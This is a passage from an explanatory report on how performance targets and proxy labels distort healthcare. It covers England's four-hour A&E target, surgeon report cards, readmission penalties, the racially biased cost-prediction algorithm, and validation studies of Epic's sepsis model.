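The strongest evidence that a waiting-time target helped patients comes from the same kind of spike that investigators had treated as a sign of gaming. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) studied England's four-hour target with a method called bunching. Without a target, the number of patients leaving A&E should change smoothly from one ten-minute period to the next, so the method estimates that smooth curve and compares it with the real one.

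The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020), an earlier summary of the research, reports that more than 10% of patients left A&E in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit. The summary covers 2011–12 and 2012–13, when most hospitals were meeting the target. The published paper estimates that the target cut affected patients' time in A&E by 21 minutes.

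Among patients affected by the target, deaths within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%, which meant about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone. The published paper reports a 14% reduction in mortality. That figure probably covers a shorter period after the visit, because a fall from 9% to 8.7% is a reduction of only about 3%.

The target also increased hospital admissions by about 12%, and some of these patients had such minor problems that doctors may have admitted them only to meet the target. The average cost per patient rose by £95. Dividing that by the 0.3-percentage-point fall in the death rate gives about £32,000 for each death avoided within the year. The Institute for Fiscal Studies considers this broadly in line with what the NHS is normally willing to pay for treatment.

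Shorter waits or extra admissions could have saved these lives. The researchers compared patients with different diagnoses, and periods when hospitals had more or fewer free beds. Deaths fell most where waits fell most, but showed no relationship with admissions. The largest reductions were among patients with sepsis, stroke and other vascular conditions, for whom minutes can matter. There was no effect among patients with several types of cancer. This is reassuring because a flaw in the method that falsely showed fewer deaths would probably have done so for them too. In a summary on VoxEU, the researchers say their comparison does not prove cause and effect.

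These results make it unlikely that the four-hour spike was only false record-keeping, since recording an earlier departure time wouldn't help a patient with sepsis, but they don't rule out some falsification. The estimate depends on the smooth curve, which nobody can observe, and it covers a period several years after the gaming that Bevan and Hood described.

Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. Using data from 18 of the country's 20 health boards between 2006 and 2012, the Health Research Council of New Zealand reports that the six-hour target was associated with hundreds fewer deaths. But every board got the target at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and other changes in care could explain part of the fall. An Australian study of 16 hospitals found that a four-hour limit reduced crowding, but according to Open Forum, the study left it unclear whether fewer patients died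 within 30 days.

A study of English hospitals from 2002 to 2007 found no sign that the four-hour target did harm. *Implementing performance improvement in New Zealand emergency departments*, the plan for the New Zealand research, criticizes that study for looking only at deaths and admissions. Hospitals game targets in different ways, so the effects can disappear in national averages.

### Neglect of what the target left out

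In the clearest case of serious harm, a major English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. Tests for altered records might not have found this, because the hospital could have recorded every new patient's wait accurately.

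England's four-hour A&E target also gives hospitals no further reason to hurry once a patient has waited longer than that. The Independent's *Long waits in A&E rise sharply* reports that 73.5% of A&E patients left within four hours over the winter of 2025–26, up from 72.1% a year earlier. Yet in January 2026 a record 71,517 people waited more than 12 hours for a bed after a doctor had decided to admit them.

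These figures show that performance against the four-hour target can improve while an important part of emergency care gets worse. They don't show that the target caused hospitals to neglect the longest waits, since a shortage of beds would affect the sickest patients most, as they are the ones who need admission. The National Audit Office estimates that 1.7 million people spent more than 12 hours in A&E in 2025, according to LBC's *More than 1.7m waited over 12 hours in A&E last year*. The NHS has begun to count some of what the four-hour figure misses. NHS England's *Warm weather and World Cup drives record NHS demand* gives a daily average of 2,432 instances of "corridor care" in emergency departments in its second set of monthly figures.

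US hospitals are judged by a different measure, the share of patients who leave an emergency department before a clinician has seen them. Higher rates tend to go with worse outcomes for patients, so it is a reasonable warning sign. But it now affects hospitals' payments and reputations, and Chhabra (2026) argues in *When Metrics Replace Values* that this has turned it into a target that distorts care.

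The easiest way to lower the number of patients who leave without being seen is to have a doctor briefly examine people in the waiting room. Most patients then go back to waiting, often without a clear handover to another clinician. A patient who gives up at that point no longer counts as having left unseen, even if nobody has treated her problem. Those who leave also tend to be younger and less ill, so hospitals can improve their figures by giving quick attention to the patients who need it least.

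Chhabra accepts that such changes can also benefit patients and that hospitals need some way to measure access to care. The article is a short ethical argument with no new data, though it cites earlier work in which improvements on the measure did not always lead to better outcomes. Whether a doctor in the waiting room does harm depends on what she would otherwise be doing. The target has helped if she spots a heart attack in a patient who would otherwise have waited two hours.

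A hospital can neglect something even when it is judged on a metric that reflects what patients want, such as pain relief. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, used to base part of hospitals' payments on patients' ratings of how well staff had managed their pain. Strong opioids relieve pain quickly, but a survey about a hospital stay doesn't measure addiction months later. Venkatesh, Raza and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI*, report that Medicare stopped using the scores for payment because of growing concern that they encouraged over-prescription. That concern is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the incentive changed what doctors prescribed.

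### Choosing patients who improve the figures

When a metric depends on which patients a doctor accepts, refusing the sickest can look like better care. In the early 1990s, New York State began publishing hospitals' and individual surgeons' death rates for heart bypass surgery. Edward Hannan and colleagues reported that deaths fell even after allowing for how ill the patients were. Critics replied that surgeons might be turning away patients whose risks the adjustment didn't fully capture.

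The death rate among surgery patients can't settle this because it leaves out anyone the surgeons refused, so researchers need to follow everyone with the heart condition. David Dranove and colleagues did this for older heart attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania, and concluded that the report cards led surgeons to select healthier patients and left the sickest worse off. Both findings may be true, since surgeons may have become better at operating and also more reluctant to operate on the people who needed it most.

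Surgeons have a reason to be cautious even if the adjustment for patients' illness is fair, because it can't remove the effect of chance on small numbers of deaths. Bevan and Hood put the typical death rate at about 2%. Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 people a year, each with a 2% risk of dying. She should expect two deaths, but she has a 13% chance of having none and a 14% chance of having four or more. So about one in seven average surgeons would have at least double the expected death rate in any given year.

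Suppose she is asked to operate on someone with a 20% risk of dying. Perfect risk adjustment would add 0.2 to her expected deaths and treat her fairly over many such cases. But if this patient dies, her death rate for the year will still rise by about a percentage point, and she may not trust the public to understand the adjustment. She may therefore be reluctant to operate, even though this patient may have more to gain from surgery than anyone else on her list. However, Bevan and Hood describe the evidence they cite for surgeons avoiding high-risk cases as anecdotal.

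Readmission rates create a similar problem when a patient leaves hospital. Since 2012 Medicare has cut payments to US hospitals where more patients than expected return within 30 days. The idea was that better treatment and follow-up would prevent many of these returns, and readmissions did fall.

Hospitals can also lower their readmission figure without improving care, for example by keeping a returning patient "under observation" without formally admitting her. Lines notes that observation stays in the US have become longer and more common, and that researchers have attributed this partly to efforts to reduce readmissions and partly to full wards and sound medical reasons. Nautilus' *Are Healthcare Metrics Hurting Healthcare?* (2018) claims that hospitals also delayed some readmissions until day 31 and discouraged others, and that this raised mortality. The essay cites no studies for this,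 and researchers still dispute whether the penalties led to more deaths.

Teams led by Rishi Wadhera and Ankur Gupta found that deaths after discharge had risen among heart failure patients, which is consistent with hospitals keeping out people who needed to return. A team led by Rohan Khera found no increase that it could link to the penalties. The disagreement is largely about what would have happened without the penalties. If deaths were already rising before the programme began, a simple before-and-after comparison would make the programme look responsible for a trend it didn't cause. And if hospitals stop admitting milder cases, the patients they admit will be sicker on average, so their death rate can rise even if nobody's care gets worse.

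A readmission rate is misleading on its own because a patient who dies at home can't be readmitted. Suppose 20 of every 100 discharged patients would return within 30 days. If two of those 20 die before they can come back, the readmission rate falls from 20% to 18%, and the hospital appears to have improved. Counting patients who either died or returned would keep the figure at 20%.

### What set the helpful targets apart

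The four-hour target worked best where the thing it measured was closely related to patients' recovery. Faster treatment can save someone with sepsis, whatever the hospital's reason for providing it. A brief examination in a waiting room is much less closely related to recovery.

The target also covered everyone who arrived, which left hospitals less room to choose patients. The Institute for Fiscal Studies suggests that this helped people whose illness was serious but hard to diagnose. It warns that a faster target for named conditions could miss those patients and tempt hospitals to manipulate diagnoses. English ambulance services could already decide which calls their eight-minute target covered, because it applied only to calls they classed as life-threatening. The share of emergency calls in that class ranged from under 10% to over 50% across services.

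It also mattered whether the staff responsible for the target could control the cause of the delay. Emergency departments often fill up because the wards have no free beds, which emergency staff can't fix. Hospital 2 in New Zealand treated the target as a problem for the whole hospital and opened a discharge ward to free surgical beds. Hospitals 1 and 3 left it mainly to the emergency department, and neither had fully reached 95% by the end of 2012. But Hospital 4 also involved the whole hospital and still gamed the target heavily, so shared responsibility doesn't prevent gaming. Four hospitals are too few to show how much it helps.

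Timing may explain some of the difference. A hospital with obvious delays can often make real improvements quickly, but the last few percentage points may be easier to gain by altering records. Tenbensel and colleagues found more gaming the closer a hospital was to the target, and suggest adapting measures that show signs of losing their effect after two or three years. England's experience doesn't fit that timetable neatly, because the estimate of 15,000 fewer deaths is for 2012–13, about a decade after A&E waiting times first counted towards the star ratings.

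## How does an organisation end up predicting the wrong thing?

The hospital targets in England and New Zealand changed what staff did. A poorly chosen label causes harm earlier, because the developer picks it before anyone uses the model. It is also harder to notice, because the model's accuracy figures are usually calculated using the same label.

### How developers choose a label

Suppose a hospital wants a model that finds emergency patients who are having a heart attack. To train it, a developer needs a column in the records with a value for each past patient, and more than one column could work. Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, mentions troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and ST-elevation, a pattern on a heart tracing. He also asks how researchers would get the data with an unlimited budget. For heart attacks,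 they might image every patient's coronary arteries.

To save money, developers tend to choose as the prediction target a column of data that is already complete and costs nothing to collect, often one created for another purpose such as billing. They then train the model on some patients and test it on others. This shows whether the model works on new patients, but its predictions are still checked against the same column. If the column is wrong in a consistent way, the model can score well by reproducing the error.

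*Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2017) examined which entries in a patient's record best predicted a future stroke. The best predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a risk factor for stroke (recounted in Thomas and Uminsky, 2020, *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*). All three appear in the records of people who use health care a lot. A stroke entered the data only if the patient reached a doctor, had the right tests and received a billing code. Models that use billing codes to define sepsis share this weakness.

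Cases are more likely to be missed in some groups than in others. *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments* (Philip and Ozkaya, 2024) found that emergency doctors in Florida were roughly twice as likely to miss a stroke in a Black patient as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less often.

In a hypothetical example, 20 people have a stroke in each of two groups of 1,000 patients. Doctors miss 4 of the strokes in one group and 8 in the other, so the records show 16 and 12. A model that predicts a risk of 1.6% for the first group and 1.2% for the second is perfectly calibrated against the records, although the true risk is 2% in both. A model that correctly predicted 2% for everyone would look less well calibrated against the same records.

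Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that health data are especially prone to this because both the outcome and the inputs are measured imperfectly, so a model can reproduce and even magnify existing errors. Their later paper, *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), adds that this source of racial bias is harder to detect than others. In the stroke example, an auditor who compared predictions with recorded strokes in each group would find nothing wrong.

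### Predicting cost instead of need

The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, which outside researchers can rarely see, and linked them to patients' medical records. By industry estimates, health organisations apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

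The extra care included dedicated nurses and additional appointments with family doctors. Health systems wanted to give this care to the patients who would benefit most. Because benefit is hard to predict, they assumed that the patients with the greatest health needs would benefit most. The manufacturer then used each patient's total medical costs in the following year as the label for need.

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

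At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26%. Measurements of blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol, kidney function and anaemia also showed that Black patients were less healthy than white patients with the same score. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were. The researchers suggest possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors, but their data do not show how much each contributed.

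To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They swapped the white patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, Mullainathan's slides on the same work, gives 36.1% for the simulation, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

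The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
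|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the label it was trained to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues call the models' performance "notably similar", though the patients selected by the chronic-conditions model had about 40% more of those conditions than the patients selected by the cost model. The share of Black patients was nearly twice as high under the chronic-conditions model, but still well below the simulated 46.5%, partly because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a model has to predict in advance.

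Predicting cost made some sense because saving money was one of the programme's aims, and whether a label is wrong depends on the goal. But these programmes save money by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on things like primary care. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget would have had reason to predict avoidable cost rather than total cost.

The number of chronic conditions is also a flawed label. Patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed conditions, so if Black patients get less care, the real gap in illness could be larger than the study found. None of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from a nurse's help, and the sickest patients are not necessarily the ones extra appointments help most.

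### What happened after the study

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on its own national data from about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

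The 2019 paper describes further work with the manufacturer aimed at including better labels in a future version. This work is good evidence that the error was easy to reduce, since the new label used the existing inputs and training process. It doesn't show that the company released the change or that patients got better care.

A later article from Brookings, a US research institute, proposes turning the finding into a routine check in which regulators ask whether an algorithm predicts its "ideal target" accurately and equitably. From the company, they would need only the algorithm's scores, so it could keep its methods secret. But they would also need a trustworthy measure of the ideal target, and developers usually choose a proxy because they lack one.

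Another option is to keep the label and require the model to satisfy a statistical rule about fairness between groups. *Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) argues that popular rules of this kind often harm people in marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off. When the label is the source of the problem, changing it seems the better place to start.

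### When the stated goal changes to fit the data

Mistakes like this can also survive the design stage because developers redefine success. *Burying the Lead* (Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues, 2025) analysed published designs for clinical decision support tools built with machine learning on electronic health records. It found that developers relied on whatever data were available, which could leave a tool unable to serve its clinical goal. In their articles, developers then cited other goals to justify continuing, and imprecise descriptions of what a model did could hide its limits.

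Suppose doctors want to know which patients can safely leave intensive care. The records show which discharged patients came back, but not how the patients who stayed would have done if they had left. A developer trains a model to predict returns and describes it as "supporting discharge decisions". When a doctor objects that she can't use it to decide whether to discharge a patient, the developer replies that it will help managers plan beds.

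Planning beds may be a good use for the model. But if the hospital uses it that way, it should test the model on bed planning and compare it with other ways to plan beds, instead of treating it as a partial solution to the original problem. Kernahan and colleagues focused on tools with invalid labels, so their work shows how the problem persists but not how common it is.

Vague wording also lets developers and doctors use the same word for different things. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of an argument by the philosopher Eran Tal, a doctor wants to know what the diagnosis would be if every patient had timely and accurate tests. A developer who trains on ordinary records instead predicts the diagnosis the patient will actually receive. Treating the two as the same makes the model look more accurate than it is.

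### The same mistake outside medicine

Thomas and Uminsky collected cases from several other fields. YouTube used watch time as a proxy for viewers' happiness with its videos, and its owner, Google, wrote in 2012 that more watching was a sign of happier viewers. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, argued that this rewarded conspiracy theories, because viewers who come to believe the rest of the media is lying keep watching YouTube.

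Watch time is a weak proxy for satisfaction. Someone may watch for three hours and wish afterwards that she hadn't, and a system that uses watch time as its label would still count those hours as satisfaction. The evidence that Russians manipulated YouTube's algorithm is less clear. In one week of April 2019, Chaslot analysed 84,695 videos and found that YouTube recommended a video by the Russian state broadcaster RT from an unusually large number of channels. He took this as a sign that Russians had learned to manipulate the algorithm, but the video had only about 55,000 views, and a count of recommendations can't show what caused them.

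When Thomas and Uminsky wrote, at least 22 US states graded essays with software that focused on easily counted features such as sentence length, vocabulary and spelling. These features probably tend to accompany good writing in ordinary essays, but the software also gave high marks to computer-generated gibberish full of sophisticated words. It also gave essays by students in mainland China higher marks than expert human graders did, possibly because some students had memorised passages. Finding either problem took a human reader, because checking the software's marks against its own list of features would not have revealed it.

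US school systems also judged teachers by their students' test scores, which depend partly on what other teachers did. Suppose a class's true level is 60, but last year's teacher altered the answer sheets so that the records show 75. This year's honest teacher raises the class to 66. Her students have gained 6 points, but the records show a fall of 9. Thomas and Uminsky report that such teachers risked penalties or dismissal, and that one system led to the firing of teachers whom others had described as "creative and motivating". Descriptions like these can show that a score is wrong, which is one reason Thomas and Uminsky want organisations to combine metrics with people's own accounts.

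### How to test a label

A developer can start by asking which patients the label leaves out. Patients who were never tested for a heart attack have no test result, and labelling them all as healthy would train the model to repeat doctors' oversights. Slides from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) describe how Mullainathan and Obermeyer dealt with this in a study of heart attack testing. They used the test results of patients who had them, and checked the later health of untested patients to find heart attacks that doctors had missed. This method may not find them all, since a patient who later goes to a different hospital may still be missing from the data.

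An organisation can also check whose past decisions the label reflects by imagining that staff had behaved differently while the patients stayed the same. A patient's troponin level at a given moment wouldn't change, but her medical costs would, and so would a label based on transfers to intensive care.

Arrest records are a flawed measure of crime because they also depend on what the police do. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model more information can then make it worse. For example, residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood might commit slightly fewer crimes than similar people elsewhere but be arrested more often. Adding neighbourhood to the model would then improve its predictions of arrests but worsen its predictions of crime. The paper recommends leaving out any feature that, after accounting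 for the other features, is related to the proxy (arrests) in one direction and to the true outcome (crime) in the other. This requires some independent knowledge of the true outcome, but often only enough to judge the direction of the relationship.

The most informative test is to retrain the model on a second label, a different measure of the same goal, and compare the people each version selects. If the two lists are nearly the same, the choice of label matters little. If they differ as much as they did in the cost study, the accuracy figures can't show which label is better, and the organisation has to decide which is closer to what it wants.

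The second label should have different weaknesses from the first. Medical costs and the number of appointments both depend on access to care, so agreement between them would prove little. A better example, from Mullainathan's slides, is a model that reads knee X-rays. When researchers trained it on patients' reported pain instead of the standard clinical grade, it explained much of the racial gap in pain that the grade had not. Patients' reports have their own problems, but they don't come from the same clinical judgement as the grade.

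A label that fails all of these tests can still be worth using, because the alternative is often human judgement, which has its own faults. The cost study offers some support for this. The patients who joined the programme made up 1.3% of the sample and had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions. If the hospital had instead enrolled the same number of patients with the highest predicted costs, those patients would have had 4.7% of the conditions, though the share who were Black would have fallen from 19.2% to 17.2%.

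This comparison probably makes the model look better than it is. The simulation ignored administrative rules and other practical reasons a patient might not enrol. The doctors were also already using the algorithm's scores, so the comparison doesn't show what they would have done without those scores. A model can also repeat the same mistake in every hospital that buys it, whereas individual doctors make different mistakes. Even so, a hospital with no better label might reasonably have used predicted cost to find seriously ill patients whom its doctors were overlooking.

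In this case the organisation had a better label, the number of chronic conditions. If it had enrolled the patients predicted to have the most, they would have accounted for 7.6% of all chronic conditions, more than twice the actual figure, and 29.2% of those enrolled would have been Black.

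## Why can a model with a high score be of little use on the ward?

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has it. Prompt treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easy to confuse with those of other illnesses, so a few hours' warning would be valuable. In 2018 Epic, the records company behind the Deterioration Index, released a model meant to give that warning. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care.

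Published AUROCs for the model's two versions range from 0.47 to 0.94. Some of that spread reflects a real improvement between versions. Much of the rest comes from researchers' choices about what to count as sepsis, which scores to include, and whether to evaluate the model once per hospital stay or once per score.

### The first version in Michigan

The first version gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. Epic built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it with little independent evidence of how well it worked.

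*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63.

At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of all hospitalisations, and 843 of these involved sepsis. Alerts were right 12% of the time, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of all cases.

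The model's AUROC of 0.63 measures how well it ranks patients. MedCity News (2021) mistook this for accuracy and reported that the model classified patients correctly only 63% of the time. At a threshold of 6, the model classified about 80% of hospitalisations correctly, compared with 93% for never sending an alert.

An alert helps most when staff would otherwise have been late. The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but all except 183 of them got antibiotics on time anyway. It flagged 38 hospitalisations, with or without sepsis, for each patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up. About 40% of the patients with sepsis whom the model missed, or roughly 680, also got antibiotics late or not at all. The model therefore flagged only about one in five of the patients with sepsis whom doctors were slow to treat.

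Epic disputed the study. According to Healthcare Innovation, the company said Michigan had set a low threshold, which would produce more false positives. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases without changing the AUROC. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* notes that Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range Epic recommended. Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. That is a separate question from predictive accuracy, since a model with a mediocre AUROC could still prompt useful care.

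### What counted as sepsis

The more important disagreement was about how Epic had labelled sepsis cases. Karandeep Singh, a leader of the Michigan study, explained that Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. Epic had also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise and when.

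The Michigan team instead counted patients who met national surveillance criteria, or who had a diagnosis code together with physical signs of inflammation and organ failure. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

Evidence from elsewhere supports him. Dutta and colleagues report that a team led by Cull tested the first version against billing codes and got an AUROC of 0.83, which is at the top of Epic's range. Each figure may be right for its own definition. But Epic's definition is less useful on a ward, because a prediction of when doctors will order antibiotics gives them little information they don't already have.

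The choice of definition affects results for the second version too. Dutta and colleagues checked one set of scores, from 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, against three definitions. The AUROC was 0.85 with the definition that US public health officials use for surveillance, 0.89 with Sepsis-3, which Epic used to train the second version, and 0.94 with SEP-1, which hospitals use for quality reporting.

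The model's AUROC was highest under the SEP-1 definition of sepsis, but its alerts were less reliable than under Sepsis-3. At a threshold that weighted sensitivity and specificity equally, 6.8% of alerts were correct under SEP-1 and 11.4% under Sepsis-3, mainly because fewer than half as many encounters met the SEP-1 definition.

### Scores that arrive after treatment has begun

Suppose a patient comes in with a fever at 8:00. At 9:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The first version of the model uses antibiotic orders as an input, so her score jumps at 9:15. At 11:00 her laboratory results come back, and she now meets the formal definition of sepsis. A researcher who compares the time her score jumped with the time she met the definition will credit the model with detecting sepsis an hour and 45 minutes early, although the doctor suspected it before the score rose.

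Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They calculated the first version's performance with three different cut-offs, using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to check for sepsis, as signs of treatment.

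| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the definition and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model and the hospitalisations are the same in each row. An AUROC of 0.87 means that, by the end of a stay, the model could distinguish patients who had had sepsis from those who had not. That might help a hospital count its cases, but it is too late to help the patient. Before doctors had acted, the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance. The positive predictive value of 5% was about the same as the overall rate of sepsis, so an alert at that stage was no better than picking a patient at random.

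The last row may be too strict. A doctor who orders a lactate test may only suspect sepsis, and an alert could still persuade her to start treatment sooner. Lactate was the first of these orders in 47% of the hospitalisations with sepsis. But when the researchers used only antibiotics and fluids as the cut-off, the AUROC was still only 0.55. An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data about each patient, so some of the drop may be unrelated to the model's use of doctors' orders.

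Alerts also came late in actual use. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston that were using the model's first version. In half of the visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

The share of correct alerts in the Houston results also depends heavily on how soon after an alert sepsis has to begin. If an alert counts as correct when the patient has sepsis at any point in the stay, 31% of alerts were correct. If sepsis has to begin within six hours after the alert, the figure falls to 7.6%. A hospital that saw only the first figure would expect about four times as many timely warnings as its staff would get.

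### The second version, and the differences between hospitals

Other hospitals' results for the first version were similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 sets of results from three studies and got a pooled AUROC of 0.65. Two of the 11 come from Michigan in overlapping periods, so they probably share some patients. But the other nine, each from a different hospital, ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below the range Epic had reported.

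A hospital can't assume a model will perform as well there as it does on average. In the nine-hospital study, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The two hospitals with the highest rates of sepsis, about 12%, had the two lowest AUROCs. Sepsis may be harder to detect among patients who already have many abnormal readings.

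Epic released a second version in 2022, which replaced billing codes with the Sepsis-3 definition. That definition requires signs of organ failure around the time doctors order antibiotics and a culture. Hospitals can also retrain the model on their own records, which Epic calls localisation. The company's own tests gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had localised it. To make the sites comparable, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The table shows their results. The number of encounters flagged per 1,000 is calculated from the sepsis rate and the positive predictive value.

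| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters flagged per 1,000 | About 190 | About 150 | About 85 | About 55 |
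| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version outperformed the first at every site and threshold on the same encounters. The first version's AUROCs on those encounters were 0.65 to 0.84. This time, Epic's own figures were close to what outsiders found.

MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but an alert there was less likely to be right than one in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Emory had the second-highest AUROC but the shortest warning time. The thresholds differ too much for one hospital to copy another's. At Michigan, the model missed 40% of cases with a threshold of 14, and it would have missed well over 40% with Emory's threshold of 37.

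The 60% figure was also calculated without some of the patients who had sepsis. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded anyone who met the definition of sepsis before then. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. If the model catches 60% of the remaining 70%, it gives a warning in about 42% of all cases. Some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill that staff didn't need a warning.

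The second version depends much less on doctors having already acted. When the researchers used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, and the median warning before that order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 at Michigan. Dutta and colleagues also found no drop for Sepsis-3 when they removed scores from after antibiotics or cultures, but removing scores from after the first lactate test lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that performance did not fall significantly before doctors recognised sepsis, which seems too generous if ordering a lactate test is a sign that they had recognised it.

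The Sepsis-3 label, like the stroke label, leaves out patients whose illness nobody treats, so an alert about one of them counts as false. The four sites also showed the alerts to staff during the study, so an alert could have prompted the orders that turned a patient into a recorded case. However, sepsis rates there did not change after the new version arrived.

### One result per stay or one per score

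A model that updates every 15 minutes can produce hundreds of scores for one patient, and researchers have to decide how to turn them into a single result. Most take one score from each hospital stay. The alternative is to check every score separately.

Suppose the model scores a patient once an hour. Her score passes the alert threshold at hours 5, 6, 7, 20, 21 and 38 of her stay, and sepsis begins at hour 42. A researcher who counts each stay once might use only her highest score from the eight hours before sepsis. That score, at hour 38, passed the threshold, so the stay counts as a success and the calculation leaves out the five earlier alerts.

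A researcher who evaluates each score separately checks whether sepsis began within eight hours of that score. By this method, only the alert at hour 38 was right, so five of the six alerts were false. All eight scores from hour 34 to hour 41 should have been high, but only one was, so the model's sensitivity for this patient is 12.5% instead of 100%.

In a 2026 preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues applied both methods to 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals near Boston. The hospitals had not localised the second version and ran it silently, so its scores could not influence staff. The evaluation used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point.

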